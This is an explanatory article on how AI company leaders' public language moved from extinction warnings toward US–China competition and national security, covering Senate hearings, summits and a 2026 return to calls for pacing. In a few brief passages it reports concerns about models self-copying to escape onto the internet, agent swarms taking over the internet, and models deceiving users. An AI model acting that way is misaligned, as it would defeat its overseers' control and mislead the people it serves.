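# How AI company leaders moved from extinction warnings to competition and national security after 2024

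## Two ways of talking about AI, and who uses them

Since 2023, leaders of the major artificial intelligence (AI) companies have publicly described their technology in two main ways. They have called it a danger that could kill or permanently disempower humanity, which governments should therefore control. They have also described it as a contest that the United States has to win, usually against China, so governments should help American companies build faster. Extinction warnings were prominent in 2023, and talk of competition and national security grew from mid-2024 through 2025. The warnings returned in September 2026, while company leaders continued to use the argument about China.

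The companies are frontier developers, also called labs, which train the most capable general AI models. These models can write, program, answer questions and carry out long tasks on a computer. Eight of the companies' leaders make most of the public statements.

- Sam Altman is co-founder and chief executive of OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT.
- Dario Amodei is co-founder and chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models.
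- Demis Hassabis co-founded Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, and ran it until August 2026; he now chairs it and is chief scientist of Alphabet, Google's parent company.
- Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI with Altman, heads SpaceX and its AI business SpaceXAI, formerly xAI, the maker of Grok.
- Mark Zuckerberg is chief executive of Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram and trains its own models.
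- Sundar Pichai is chief executive of both Google and Alphabet.
- Satya Nadella is chief executive and chairman of Microsoft, an early and very large investor in OpenAI.
- Mustafa Suleyman runs Microsoft AI, the company's model-building arm; he co-founded DeepMind with Hassabis and in 2023 led a start-up, Inflection AI.

### Three framings

The communication scholar Robert Entman defined framing in 1993 as selecting some aspects of a subject and making them stand out. The selection suggests what the problem is, what causes it, how to judge it and what to do about it. By emphasizing different aspects, speakers can present the same AI model as a possible cause of human extinction, an export product or a weapon.

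In the existential framing, AI is mainly something that could kill or permanently disempower humanity. The danger falls on everyone, whichever country built the system, and the natural remedies are safety testing, licences, international oversight or slower development. Altman gave a well-known example of this framing in 2023 when he told the podcast StrictlyVC that the bad case was "lights out for all of us". Capital Brief later used the line to criticise the industry in *AI leaders can’t sell doom and expect applause*.

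In the competitiveness framing, AI is mainly a contest for economic and technological lead, usually between the United States and China. Altman also used this framing in a July 2024 Washington Post op-ed, which *Sam Altman issues call to arms* (Ma, 2024) reported at length. He wrote that the United States was ahead in AI but that "continued leadership is far from guaranteed". In this framing, the problem is falling behind, and the remedies are data centers, power plants and chips. Many people who talk this way also argue that the United States must reach advanced AI before China and should therefore avoid rules that slow its companies. This is the race argument, and it does not follow from the competitiveness framing alone. In the same op-ed, Altman asked for clarity on export controls (US limits on selling advanced AI chips and chip-making tools to China and some other countries) and for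 worldwide norms on how to develop and deploy AI.

In the national-security framing, AI is mainly a matter of military strength, espionage, cyberattack and defense. Altman used this framing in the op-ed too. In a passage that Axios (2024) printed with an interview, he warned that authoritarian governments that took the lead in AI would spy on their own citizens in new ways or create "next-generation cyberweapons to use against other countries".

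Arguments about competitiveness and national security tend to appear together, as they did in Altman's op-ed, because the rival is usually the same. For many purposes they can be treated as one way of talking about AI and the existential framing as the other. National security and extinction are harder to separate, since people bring up cyberattacks and biological weapons when discussing either. It helps to ask where the danger comes from and whom it threatens. Altman wrote about cyberweapons in the hands of a hostile government, whereas Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, worried that a swarm of AI agents, with no foreign state directing them, might act against their makers' intentions and take over the entire internet.

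### The extinction statement of May 2023

On May 30, 2023, the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, released its one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk*, which begins "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" and ranks that risk with pandemics and nuclear war. More than 350 executives, researchers and engineers signed it, according to the New York Times article *AI Poses Risk of Extinction*.

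Altman, Amodei, Hassabis and Suleyman all signed the extinction statement. Musk, Pichai and Nadella do not appear among the prominent signatories, but people who worked close to them do: two co-founders of xAI, Google senior vice president James Manyika, and Microsoft's chief technology officer Kevin Scott and chief scientific officer Eric Horvitz. The Center noted in its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) that no leaders from Meta had signed. IT Brew (2023) singled out the absence of Yann LeCun, who led Meta's AI research. LeCun had won the Turing Award, the highest prize in computing, as had Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, whose names head the list.

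The May 2023 statement committed its signers to very little. Two months earlier another nonprofit, the Future of Life Institute, had published an open letter asking labs to stop training their most powerful models for six months. Musk signed it, but Altman did not, complaining that it lacked "technical nuance about where we need the pause". Fortune (2023) observed that the new statement had hardly more nuance but left out the contentious pause. People who disagreed about every remedy could therefore sign it. So a signatory who later talked about beating China broke no promise he had made in May 2023, which is one reason to be careful with the charge of hypocrisy.

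### Framing, belief and policy position

Anyone can read a leader's framing in the text, but outsiders have to infer a belief, such as the odds a leader privately gives to catastrophe. A policy position is support for or opposition to a particular measure. A leader can change any one of these without changing the others.

Amodei kept warning about the dangers of AI but changed his view on what to do about them. He signed the extinction statement in 2023. In September 2026, he said that slowing AI "made little sense back then" because researchers could not learn much about controlling stronger models from the weak ones they had. By 2026 he thought the models were good enough to learn from, and he asked for a slowdown.

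Altman's op-ed, by contrast, shows that at least one regulatory idea from his period of extinction warnings survived the change of language for a time. Although he had shifted his emphasis to rivalry with authoritarian states, he revived his earlier proposal for a body like the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear programs. He also suggested a second model, the organization that coordinates the internet's domain name system.

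How company leaders talk about AI also depends on the occasion. In September 2026, Anthropic's prospectus for its planned stock market listing leaked. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that in the prospectus the company set out a path to a valuation above $2 trillion and warned investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". US securities law requires companies to disclose material risks, so the lawyers might have wanted such a warning whatever the executives believed. Similarly, a chief executive who leaves extinction out of a speech about power plants may still worry about it.

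Leaders' actions are not a much better guide to their beliefs than their words. Musk sued OpenAI over its turn to profit, and Axios's *The death of AI idealism* reported that he spent two days in court in 2026 repeating his fear that AI could kill everyone. He was running a for-profit AI lab at the time. That can be read as a sign of insincerity, but it is also consistent with real fear, because someone who expects less careful people to build a dangerous technology anyway has a reason to build it first. Amodei applies this reasoning to states. He wrote in September 2026 that refraining from building AI either deprives humanity of the benefits or "places AI in the hands of authoritarian powers". A leader who starts talking about China may therefore have changed his mind, be addressing a different audience, or have come to favor competition because he still fears catastrophe.

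One sentence in Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) combines both ways of talking about AI. It says that stopping or pausing AI development is "both infeasible and undesirable", first because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". Amodei then mentions the benefits of AI and says he believes it can be built safely, adding in brackets that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". A reader could reasonably class the sentence under competitiveness, because it refers to rivalry between states, or as existential, because it refers to a danger grave enough to make a company give up its work. In the next sentence, Amodei asks for slower development.

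According to Semafor, his earlier essay *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026) similarly argued that democracies must move fast enough to outpace autocracies and carefully enough to avoid catastrophe.

### When the language changed

Altman's op-ed appeared more than three months before Donald Trump won the presidential election of November 2024, so Trump's victory cannot have started the shift, though it may well have sped it up. A company can also prepare for an election result before it comes. In an interview accompanying the op-ed, Altman told Axios that OpenAI would "proudly work with whoever is the next president".

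The change of tone in 2026 began partly among the staff. In July more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort on the tools for pacing, which means deliberately limiting how fast AI capabilities advance so that safety work can keep up. By the autumn all four leaders who had signed the extinction statement were urging caution again. Altman and Hassabis endorsed Amodei's September call to slow down, as did Musk. Suleyman described AI that improves AI as a dangerous capability. *Really, really nervous* (Abhijith M B, 2026) contrasts his remarks with Microsoft's rush to put AI agents on people's computers.

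Still, the reversal was partial. Amodei held that democracies could slow down only as far as the US lead over China allowed. Berkowitz (2026) quoted this limit in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, alongside objections from Silicon Valley that adversaries would catch up. Seventeen days after his essay, Amodei joined other company heads at the White House to sign a voluntary accord on what Trump now calls "Super Intelligence". Basu summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves", while Amodei called the accord only "a start".

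- May 16, 2023: Altman asks a US Senate subcommittee to regulate powerful AI models.
- May 30, 2023: The Center for AI Safety publishes the extinction statement.
- January 2024: OpenAI drops the explicit ban on "military and warfare" uses from its usage policy.
- July 25, 2024: Altman calls for a US-led coalition to keep authoritarian states from taking the lead in AI.
- November 5, 2024: Trump wins the US presidential election.
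- January 21, 2025: Altman joins Trump at the White House to announce Stargate, a $500 billion data-center plan.
- February 10–11, 2025: Governments and company leaders meet at the AI Action Summit in Paris.
- May 8, 2025: Altman testifies again, at a Senate hearing on winning the AI race.
- January 26, 2026: Amodei publishes *The Adolescence of Technology*.
- July 28, 2026: AI company employees publish their open letter on pacing.
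- September 12, 2026: Amodei calls for slower AI development; Musk, Altman and Hassabis back him within hours.
- September 29, 2026: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia sign Trump's voluntary accord.
- November 30, 2026: Amodei outlines legislation to pace AI development and again rejects a pause.

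## Sam Altman before the Senate in 2023 and 2025

Altman testified before the US Senate on May 16, 2023 and again on May 8, 2025. The two hearings make a better comparison than most pairs of speeches because he held the same job both times, and each time he submitted a written statement and then took questions for hours. His position on licensing changed about as the usual summary says, from asking for regulation in 2023 to arguing against it in 2025. That summary is misleading on extinction, because he largely avoided the subject in 2023 too. He raised Chinese competition himself in 2023 but never mentioned China by name in 2025, even though that hearing was about beating China.

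### May 2023: a license for the most capable models

The 2023 hearing took place before a Judiciary subcommittee chaired by Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat from Connecticut, less than six months after ChatGPT's release. Altman sat beside Christina Montgomery, IBM's chief privacy and trust officer, and Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University and a well-known critic of the AI industry.

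In his written *Testimony before the U.S. Senate*, Altman (2023) called regulation of AI "essential". He asked the government to consider "licensing or registration requirements" for developing and releasing models above a capability threshold. Companies would test their models before release, have outsiders test them too, and publish the results. He also wanted a process for updating the safety standards as the technology changed and suggested that governments look at international oversight.

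He was more specific under questioning. John Kennedy, a Republican from Louisiana, asked each witness which rules they would make if they were "queen or king for a day". According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's official record, *Oversight of A.I.* (2024), Altman first proposed a new agency that would license any effort above a certain scale of capabilities and could take the license away. He also proposed tests that a model must pass before deployment, such as a check on whether it can copy itself and escape onto the internet, and audits by independent experts of whether models met the standards. When Lindsey Graham, a Republican from South Carolina, asked whether an agency should be able to put a company out of business by taking away its license, Altman said it clearly should.

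Jon Ossoff, a Democrat from Georgia, pressed Altman on where the threshold should lie. Altman said the amount of computing used to train a model would be easiest to measure, but he would rather define dangerous abilities, such as manipulating people's beliefs or helping create new biological agents. IBM would not go as far as Altman. Montgomery told Graham that she did not think the country needed a new agency and that she preferred rules for particular uses of AI.

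Altman wanted licensing to spare start-ups, open-source developers and academic researchers. He told Mazie Hirono, a Democrat from Hawaii, that the license was meant for the approach to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches humans across most mental work, and not for the models of the day. He opposed the six-month pause that the Future of Life Institute had called for, saying it made more sense to require models to meet standards than to impose a "calendar-clock pause".

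### How he answered on extinction and China

Blumenthal read out an old statement by Altman that superhuman machine intelligence is "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". He then suggested that Altman might have had jobs in mind, and asked what his biggest nightmare was. Altman talked about employment rather than extinction. He described GPT-4 as "a tool, not a creature", and said he was optimistic about the jobs of the future.

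Marcus told the senators that he did not think Altman's worst fear was unemployment and that Altman had never told them what it was. When Blumenthal invited Altman to reply, he said his worst fear was that the industry would "cause significant harm to the world", and that if the technology went wrong "it can go quite wrong". He did not say how or mention extinction, but fourteen days later he signed the statement on the risk of extinction from AI.

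Altman's first answer is understandable, since the senator had supplied the wrong reading himself. The second is harder to excuse, because by then it was clear what Marcus was asking. Kennedy later told the witnesses to assume that a "berserk wing" of the AI community might use the technology to kill everyone. In his reply, Altman proposed a test for models that copy themselves, which is the closest he came to describing a loss of control. Near the end, he also asked the senators to spend time on the risks of more capable systems, after a morning spent mostly on current ones. Marcus said that, sitting next to Altman, he could tell he was sincere about his fears. Even so, a listener who did not already know about those fears could easily have missed them.

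China came up several times, mostly at the senators' prompting. Graham warned that no world body would work without China, and Altman agreed that any standards needed to have global effect. Altman had already told Dick Durbin, a Democrat from Illinois, that the US could use its power over the chip supply to set standards that other countries would have to work with.

When Peter Welch, a Democrat from Vermont, asked in 2023 what dangers a new agency would bring, Altman first said that it might slow American industry so much that "China or somebody else" moved faster. This is the main premise of the race argument, but Altman was asking for a licensing agency at the time, and he treated foreign competition as something its designers would have to keep in mind.

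### July 2024: "no third option"

The Washington Post published Altman's op-ed, "Who will control the future of AI?", on July 25, 2024, before that year's presidential election. Unlike at a Senate hearing, no committee had set the subject. Altman argued that either the United States and its allies would develop AI and spread its benefits, or authoritarian states would use it to entrench and extend their power. "There is no third option," he wrote. He cited Vladimir Putin's remark that the winner of the AI race would rule the world, and China's plan to lead in AI by 2030.

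He then made four requests, which Axios printed in his own words:

- **Security:** companies and the government should work together to stop hackers from stealing training data and model weights, the numbers that a model learns in training and that anyone needs in order to run it.
- **Infrastructure:** policymakers should help companies build many more data centers and power plants.
- **Commercial diplomacy:** Washington should make clear how it would apply export controls and foreign investment rules, and which chips, data and code companies could place in data centers abroad.
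- **Global norms:** countries should set up new institutions for AI, perhaps modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency.

The list of four did not include a license for powerful models, and critics noticed that it placed few obligations on companies. GZERO Media's *What Sam Altman wants from Washington* described an undertone that Washington should trust the industry to regulate itself. Jason Green-Lowe ran the Center for AI Policy, which urged Congress to require safe AI. In *CAIP Responds to Altman's AI Governance Op-Ed*, he agreed with Altman about cybersecurity and export controls but said these measures were not enough.

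The claim that there is no third option is the weakest part of the op-ed. Rival states might agree on limits, as they have with some weapons, both might slow down, or several countries might end up with comparable systems and none in control. Altman's fourth request also fits badly with a choice between two camps, since Russia and China are both members of the International Atomic Energy Agency. But the claim matters to his argument. According to Ma, he added that the world would not get the most benefit and the least risk from AI unless the democratic vision prevailed. Someone who accepts this can put winning first without fearing AI any less.

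### May 2025: "Infrastructure is destiny"

Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, titled the 2025 hearing "Winning the AI Race: Strengthening U.S. Capabilities in Computing and Innovation". Altman testified alongside Lisa Su of the chip designer AMD, Michael Intrator of the data-center company CoreWeave, and Microsoft's president, Brad Smith. All four worked for companies that make money from AI or the hardware behind it, and the panel had no one in the role Marcus had filled in 2023, raising points the other witnesses left out.

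In his written statement, *Testimony of Sam Altman* (2025), Altman said the future could be almost unimaginably bright, but only if "an American-led version of AI" built on democratic values "prevails over an authoritarian one". He also wrote, "Infrastructure is destiny, and we need a lot more of it." He had used nearly the same phrase in the op-ed. He described the Stargate data-center plan and offered to help other countries build their own centers if they invested in it. He did not mention licensing or any other regulation.

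Altman's 2025 testimony included a short paragraph on safety. He said that AGI would not reach its potential "unless it's safe", and that its abilities would create new risks, which was why OpenAI had people attack its own models to find their faults. He then said that the good would outweigh the bad "by orders of magnitude". He had been optimistic in 2023 as well, when he wrote that benefits "vastly outweigh the risks", but he was then describing only the tools OpenAI had already deployed, whereas in 2025 he was talking about AGI.

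In the most quoted exchange, Cruz asked how harmful it would be to the race if America copied the European Union and set up a "heavy-handed prior approval" process for AI. "I think that would be disastrous," Altman replied (Lima-Strong, 2025, *Transcript*). To explain why, he cited limits on training data, obstacles to building chips and data centers, and anything that kept American products from reaching users. He was also nervous about setting standards too early.

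Lima-Strong summarized this as a rejection of proposals that developers vet their systems before release, which slightly overstates the exchange. Cruz had asked about government approval, and Altman later told John Hickenlooper, a Democrat from Colorado, that outside testers were a critical part of OpenAI's process. But Hickenlooper had asked only about voluntary testing, whereas in 2023 Altman had wanted the law to require testing.

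Other answers show how much room he still left for rules:

- Maria Cantwell, the committee's senior Democrat, asked whether the country needed the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency, to set standards for AI. The other three witnesses said yes. Altman said, "I don't think we need it. It can be helpful."
- Brian Schatz, a Democrat from Hawaii, asked whether self-regulation was enough. Altman said no, but that "as I've learned more about how the world works" he had become more afraid of policy going too far.
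- Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat from Minnesota, asked whether rules should depend on the level of risk. He said that made a lot of sense to him.
- Cruz asked who was winning the race. Altman put the United States ahead by "not a huge amount of time" and asked for "sensible regulation that does not slow us down".

No senator asked Altman about extinction in 2025. John Fetterman, a Democrat from Pennsylvania, came closest when he asked about the singularity, the idea that AI will start to improve itself beyond human understanding. Altman said that he felt small next to the technology, that nobody fully understood where it was going, and that people should approach it with "humility and some caution". He may well have meant much of what he meant in 2023 when he spoke of things going quite wrong, but this answer was vaguer and he did not attach a policy to it.

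### Counting the words

Altman's written statements are easier to compare than his answers, because he could prepare them in advance. The 2023 statement is about 4,460 words long without headings and references, and the 2025 statement is about 1,340, so the table also gives rates per thousand words.

| Word | 2023, uses | 2023, per 1,000 | 2025, uses | 2025, per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| safe, safer, safety | about 40 | about 9 | 1 | 0.7 |
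| risk | 10 | 2.2 | 1 | 0.7 |
| lead, led, leader, leadership | 3 | 0.7 | 8 | 6.0 |
| the same, about the US lead only | 2 | 0.4 | 4 | 3.0 |
| infrastructure | 2 | 0.4 | 3 | 2.2 |
| authoritarian | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.7 |
| China | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The fall in "safe" is the only difference large enough to be reliable. At the 2023 rate, the word and its relatives would have appeared about twelve times in the shorter 2025 text, but they appeared once. The other counts are so low that a single sentence could change them. For example, one more mention of "risk" in 2025 would have doubled its rate. The uses of "lead" also have to be read in context, since two of the eight in 2025 are just "lead to", one thanks the senators for their leadership, and one praises OpenAI's own transparency.

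The count shows a retreat from safety as a topic, but it cannot show a retreat from extinction warnings, because Altman's written statement in 2023 contained none. The word "extinction" appears in neither text. The closest passage in 2023 is about tests for autonomous behavior and for abilities that might destabilize public safety and national security. Most of the safety language that year concerned ordinary matters, such as testing GPT-4, protecting children and reporting faults, and one of the forty or so uses is the name of a product that detects child abuse images.

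The row for China shows how word counts can mislead. Altman did not name the country in either written statement. In Lima-Strong's lightly edited transcript of the 2025 hearing, he does not say the word either, although he discusses the Chinese company DeepSeek and answers several questions about China. He did not need to name the country because Cruz and others did. Counting only his own uses of "China" would suggest that he made the race argument more in 2023.

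### Different questions, or a different position?

Much of the contrast comes from the setting. Blumenthal opened the 2023 hearing by playing a fake recording of his own voice and regretting that Congress had failed to regulate social media. Cruz opened the 2025 hearing by crediting light regulation with helping America's economy outgrow Europe's. Goldman (2025), in *Sam Altman urges lawmakers against regulations*, called the two appearances worlds apart but granted that the second hearing was all about geopolitics. Altman had been invited to discuss computing capacity, so he naturally talked about data centers. No senator at that hearing asked him whether he still wanted the licensing agency.

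However, the setting does not explain the op-ed. Altman chose its subject himself, ten months before Cruz's hearing, and it already contained most of his 2025 message. The setting also does not explain his answer to Cantwell, who was plainly hoping for a yes and got one from every other witness.

Altman's own earlier reasoning counts against the other defense, that the technology had changed. He had told Hirono that licensing was for when AGI came near. In 2025 he wrote that OpenAI was confident of reaching AGI during Trump's term, which ends in January 2029. By his 2023 reasoning, that strengthened the case for licensing.

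By 2025, Altman could cite two more years of experience with regulation to support his change of position. He told Eric Schmitt, a Republican from Missouri, that OpenAI now routinely announced new products as unavailable in the European Union because of the long process a model had to go through there. Chinese progress is another possible reason for the change, but he did not emphasize it. When Cruz asked how big a deal DeepSeek's success had been, Altman said, "Not a huge deal."

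The charge that Altman reversed himself holds on one important point. In 2023 he wanted a government agency that could keep a powerful model off the market, and in 2025 he said requiring government approval before release would be disastrous. He could have said that a narrow license for a few models was different from the heavy-handed system Cruz had described. Schatz all but offered him that distinction when he said nobody on the committee was proposing European-style approval, but Altman did not take it up.

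Altman's reply to Schatz is also the best evidence of why he changed his position, since it is his own account. He said he had grown more afraid of bad regulation, but did not say he had grown less afraid of AI. Goldman pointed to less flattering changes at OpenAI: by the summer of 2024, half of the staff who had worked on the long-term risks of very powerful AI had left, and by the time of the hearing, nearly a fifth of the company worked in sales.

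Altman's position had changed again by July 2026. According to Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026), he told reporters on Capitol Hill that month that OpenAI researchers had helped shape the employees' letter on pacing. He had also talked with the White House about building tools to slow AI development in case the government ever needed them.

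## The Paris AI Action Summit of February 2025

The AI Action Summit brought governments, companies and researchers to Paris on February 10 and 11, 2025. Altman attended, three months before he told Cruz that government approval of AI models would be "disastrous". The British government had started this series of summits in 2023 to address the dangers of the most capable models, but the main subject in Paris was investment. Several company leaders made statements for the summit, so their positions are easier to compare than those of witnesses at different Senate hearings.

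### From safety to investment

The first meeting, the AI Safety Summit, took place in November 2023 at Bletchley Park in England. In the UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional" from the most capable models. They worried about cyberattacks, biotechnology and AI that people might fail to control, and they promised to study these risks together and build policies around them. One sentence also endorsed "pro-innovation" regulation, so economics was a minor theme from the start.

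The organizers of the second meeting, in May 2024, dropped the word "safety" from its name and called it the AI Seoul Summit. Ministers from 27 nations agreed to develop shared thresholds for severe risks, such as a model's ability to help someone build biological or chemical weapons. In its announcement of the agreement, the UK government also said that countries had stressed innovation and inclusivity ahead of the next summit, in France.

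France made the summit larger and changed its focus. The British had limited their summit to 100 people, while more than 1,000 came to Paris, according to *France's AI Action Summit*, by Laura Caroli of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. President Emmanuel Macron announced €109 billion of investment in French AI and advertised the country's nuclear electricity with the slogan "Plug, baby, plug". The closing statement, which the Prime Minister of Canada published, listed priorities such as wider access to AI, sustainability and good jobs. In its one short paragraph on safety, the signatories praised the earlier summits, noted the companies' voluntary commitments and promised to keep addressing "the risks of AI to information integrity".

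| Summit | Name | Governments behind the closing texts | Gravest risk in those texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 1–2, 2023 | AI Safety Summit | 28 countries and the EU | "serious, even catastrophic, harm" |
| Seoul, May 21–22, 2024 | AI Seoul Summit | 10 countries and the EU (leaders); 27 nations (ministers) | "severe risks", including biological and chemical weapons |
| Paris, February 10–11, 2025 | AI Action Summit | 58 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission | harm to "information integrity" |

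Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, an AI risk researcher who attended the summit, wrote that the organizers had "excised" discussions of risk rather than given them a lower priority. In *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, a commentary for the British defense think tank RUSI, he recalled a speaker telling delegates in an opening address that they could dismiss existential risk as science fiction. Banners in the main hall promoted "AI Science, not Science Fiction", according to RUSI's *We Need to Avert an AI Safety Winter*.

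France's plan for the summit predated Donald Trump's return to office three weeks before the event, so his return cannot fully explain the summit's direction. On July 24, 2024, the day before Altman's op-ed appeared, Pouget (2024) wrote in *France's AI Summit Is a Chance to Reshape Global Narratives on AI* that France had already "deprioritized" the risks of misuse and loss of control in favor of openness and innovation.

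### The promise that fell due in Paris

The most concrete promise of the summit series came from 16 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and xAI, which agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments in Seoul. According to AGORA's copy, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), each company would publish a safety framework by the French summit. The framework had to set thresholds at which a model's risks would be intolerable, describe how the company would keep risks below them, and explain what it would do if a model crossed one. In the extreme case, the companies promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all".

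The commitments were voluntary, and each company set its own thresholds. Some supporters saw them as a first step towards law. In the UK government's announcement, *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East*, xAI's safety adviser, Dan Hendrycks, said they helped lay "the foundation for concrete domestic regulation". In the same announcement, Aidan Gomez, chief executive of the Canadian developer Cohere, a signatory, played down the extreme risks the commitments were meant to cover. He welcomed the industry's turn to "the most pressing concerns", among which he listed misinformation, data security and bias.

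By the February deadline, six of the companies had fully met the commitments, four had partly met them and six had fallen short. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the United Nations telecommunications agency, ITU, takes these figures from a tracker run by the advocacy group The Midas Project. The group's press release, reposted in Journal of Cyber Policy's *New Report from The Midas Project Finds AI Companies Fell Short* (2025), named Meta, xAI and the French company Mistral among those that had not fully met the commitments.

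None of the companies presented its framework at the summit, and CSIS noted that they used the stage to show off new products instead. The organizers share the blame, since the summit was supposed to check on the Seoul commitments but they left this follow-up out of the program. Participants had to arrange sessions on the frameworks in hotels around the city. Some companies evidently still found the safety commitments worth signing, since Nvidia, the start-up Magic AI and the Chinese companies MiniMax and 01.ai joined three days before the summit, as MLex (2025) reported.

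### Vance's speech

JD Vance, the new US vice president, spoke on the second day. He said his subject was AI opportunity, not AI safety, which had been "the title of the conference a couple of years ago". According to the transcript in Roll Call's *Remarks* (2025), he made four main points: American AI would remain the world's "gold standard", excessive regulation could kill the industry, AI had to stay free of ideological bias, and AI would make workers more productive without replacing them.

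In the best-known line of his speech, US Vice President JD Vance said that countries would not win the AI future "by hand-wringing about safety" but by building power plants and chip factories. Near the end he added that this did not mean "all concerns about safety go out the window", but that "focus matters". He did not say which concerns should stay, and he never mentioned people losing control of AI.

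Vance's remarks on regulation were mostly about Europe. He criticized the EU's Digital Services Act, which covers online content, and its data protection law, GDPR, for burdening American companies and small firms. He said he was troubled by reports that foreign governments were considering "tightening the screws" on US tech companies, and that America "cannot and will not accept" that. He did want international rules, provided they encouraged AI development.

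The passage on incumbents in Vance's speech mattered most to the company leaders. He said that those demanding regulation most aggressively were very often those who already had an advantage in the market. When "a massive incumbent comes to us asking us for safety regulations", he said, officials should ask whom the rules would benefit. This is a charge of regulatory capture, in which established companies shape rules to protect themselves from competitors. Vance named no company, but the description fits OpenAI in 2023, when Altman asked senators for a licensing agency. The suspicion is reasonable, because licenses can keep newcomers out, but the danger may still be real, since a company can profit from a rule that the public also needs. After this speech, a chief executive who asked for safety rules could expect the White House to question his motives.

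Vance did treat AI as dangerous in the hands of authoritarian regimes, but as a national-security threat rather than an existential one. He said that some regimes had stolen AI and used it for military intelligence, surveillance and propaganda, and that his administration would "block such efforts, full stop". He said that buying their subsidized technology meant "chaining your nation to an authoritarian master". He did not name China, but his examples, cheap security cameras and 5G equipment, left little doubt that he meant it. He ended with a story about holding the Marquis de Lafayette's sword, and compared AI to weapons that are dangerous in the wrong hands and "incredible tools for liberty and prosperity in the right hands".

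### Who did not sign

The United States and the United Kingdom declined to sign the closing statement, apparently for opposite reasons. The BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration* quotes a British spokesperson as saying that the text lacked "practical clarity on global governance" and did not do enough on "harder questions around national security". Downing Street denied that it was following Washington. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, found it hard to see what in the text the government disagreed with. The government's stated objection was to what the text left out, which is at least consistent with its decision days later to rename its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute.

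The US government gave no reasons, according to the Law Gazette. CSIS repeated reports that American officials disliked the references to inclusivity, diversity and the environment and the emphasis on multilateral bodies. Ó hÉigeartaigh cites a report in the Times that the US had stipulated that the statement not mention existential risk, AI's environmental impact or the United Nations. If so, the US got only one of the three omissions it wanted, because the final text mentions the environment and the UN but not existential risk. France might well have left out existential risk anyway, given its plans since the previous summer.

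China signed the Paris statement. Israel, the Philippines, Saudi Arabia and Türkiye, which had all joined the Bletchley Declaration, are not on the list of signatories, but their absence is weaker evidence of opposition than a public refusal would be.

### What the company leaders said

Pichai, who had not signed the extinction statement in 2023, was the most cheerful. In his speech, *The AI Action Summit* (2025), he predicted "a golden age of innovation" and said that "the biggest risk could be missing out". The other risks he named were factual errors, deepfakes, effects on work, the demand for energy and unequal access. He asked governments to rely on existing laws where they could and to avoid different rules in different countries. He also suggested that every generation worries about new technology and is almost always wrong. That is a fair point about smartphones, one of his examples,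 but the scientists who signed the extinction statement were making a claim about AI in particular.

Sam Altman, who had signed the warning about extinction from AI, wrote in a Le Monde op-ed published on February 8 that AI was at the center of the "existential challenge" facing the European Union (Asia Business Daily, *Ahead of Paris AI Summit... Sam Altman Criticizes European AI Regulations*). He argued that Europe had to let innovators, builders and developers do their work (Business Day, 2025). In Paris, he said the summit had a "very different energy" from those at Bletchley and Seoul. He said people were excited and thought that "maybe we can figure out how to make this technology safe" (Axios, *"Don't miss out" replaces "doom is nigh" at Paris' AI summit*, 2025). He was at least treating safety as an unsolved problem. Fox News reported that he applauded Vance's speech.

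Three days before the summit, OpenAI (2025) published a statement that began with economic growth and then reported on its safety commitments. These covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, as well as models that act autonomously, with risk levels up to "critical". OpenAI still discussed catastrophic risks as part of a technical procedure, while its chief executive talked to the public about building.

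Hassabis is harder to classify. Ó hÉigeartaigh reports that Hassabis gave a 50% chance of AI with Einstein's intellectual abilities by 2030. That forecast is hard to reconcile with the banners about science fiction, but predicting great ability is not in itself a warning.

Amodei continued to warn of catastrophic risk. In a statement that Anthropic published, he called the summit a "missed opportunity" and said the next one should focus on three subjects. The first was keeping democracies ahead, so that authoritarian countries could not use AI to "establish global military dominance". The second was the dangers of AI itself, since terrorists or other groups might use it to make weapons of mass destruction, and people might lose control of it. He said Anthropic's research had shown that models can deceive their users and pursue unintended goals. The third was disruption to jobs. He also said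 that voluntary safety plans were not enough and that governments should enforce transparency about them.

Amodei, the leader who sounded most like the warnings of 2023, also put rivalry with authoritarian states at the top of his list. He agreed with Vance that the United States and its allies had to lead, and wanted tighter control of chips for that reason, but they disagreed about whether the winners would then be safe. A few weeks later, Amodei said on the podcast Hard Fork that when people looked back in 2026 and 2027, some of those at the conference were "going to look like fools", a remark Reece (2025) quoted on his blog. Altman and Hassabis joined his call to slow down in September 2026.

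### Did Paris change the language?

The order of events suggests that the summit reflected a change already under way. Altman had argued for American leadership and more data centers in July 2024. He published his Le Monde article, and OpenAI its statement about growth, before the summit opened, so neither can have been a response to Vance. The success of a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek in January 2025 had also given attendees a new reason to talk about competition.

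The setting still influenced what leaders said, because speakers adapt to their hosts. France had been clear for months that it wanted investment, and a chief executive who hoped to sell AI there had good reason to talk about opportunity. OpenAI executives told Axios that government leaders in private meetings cared more about getting data centers built than about safety. The executives had an interest in saying so, but Macron's and Vance's speeches make the claim believable. Amodei's statement is stronger evidence of what he believed, because it went against what the hosts wanted to hear. Paris probably did change the leaders' idea of what governments would reward.

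### New Delhi, February 2026

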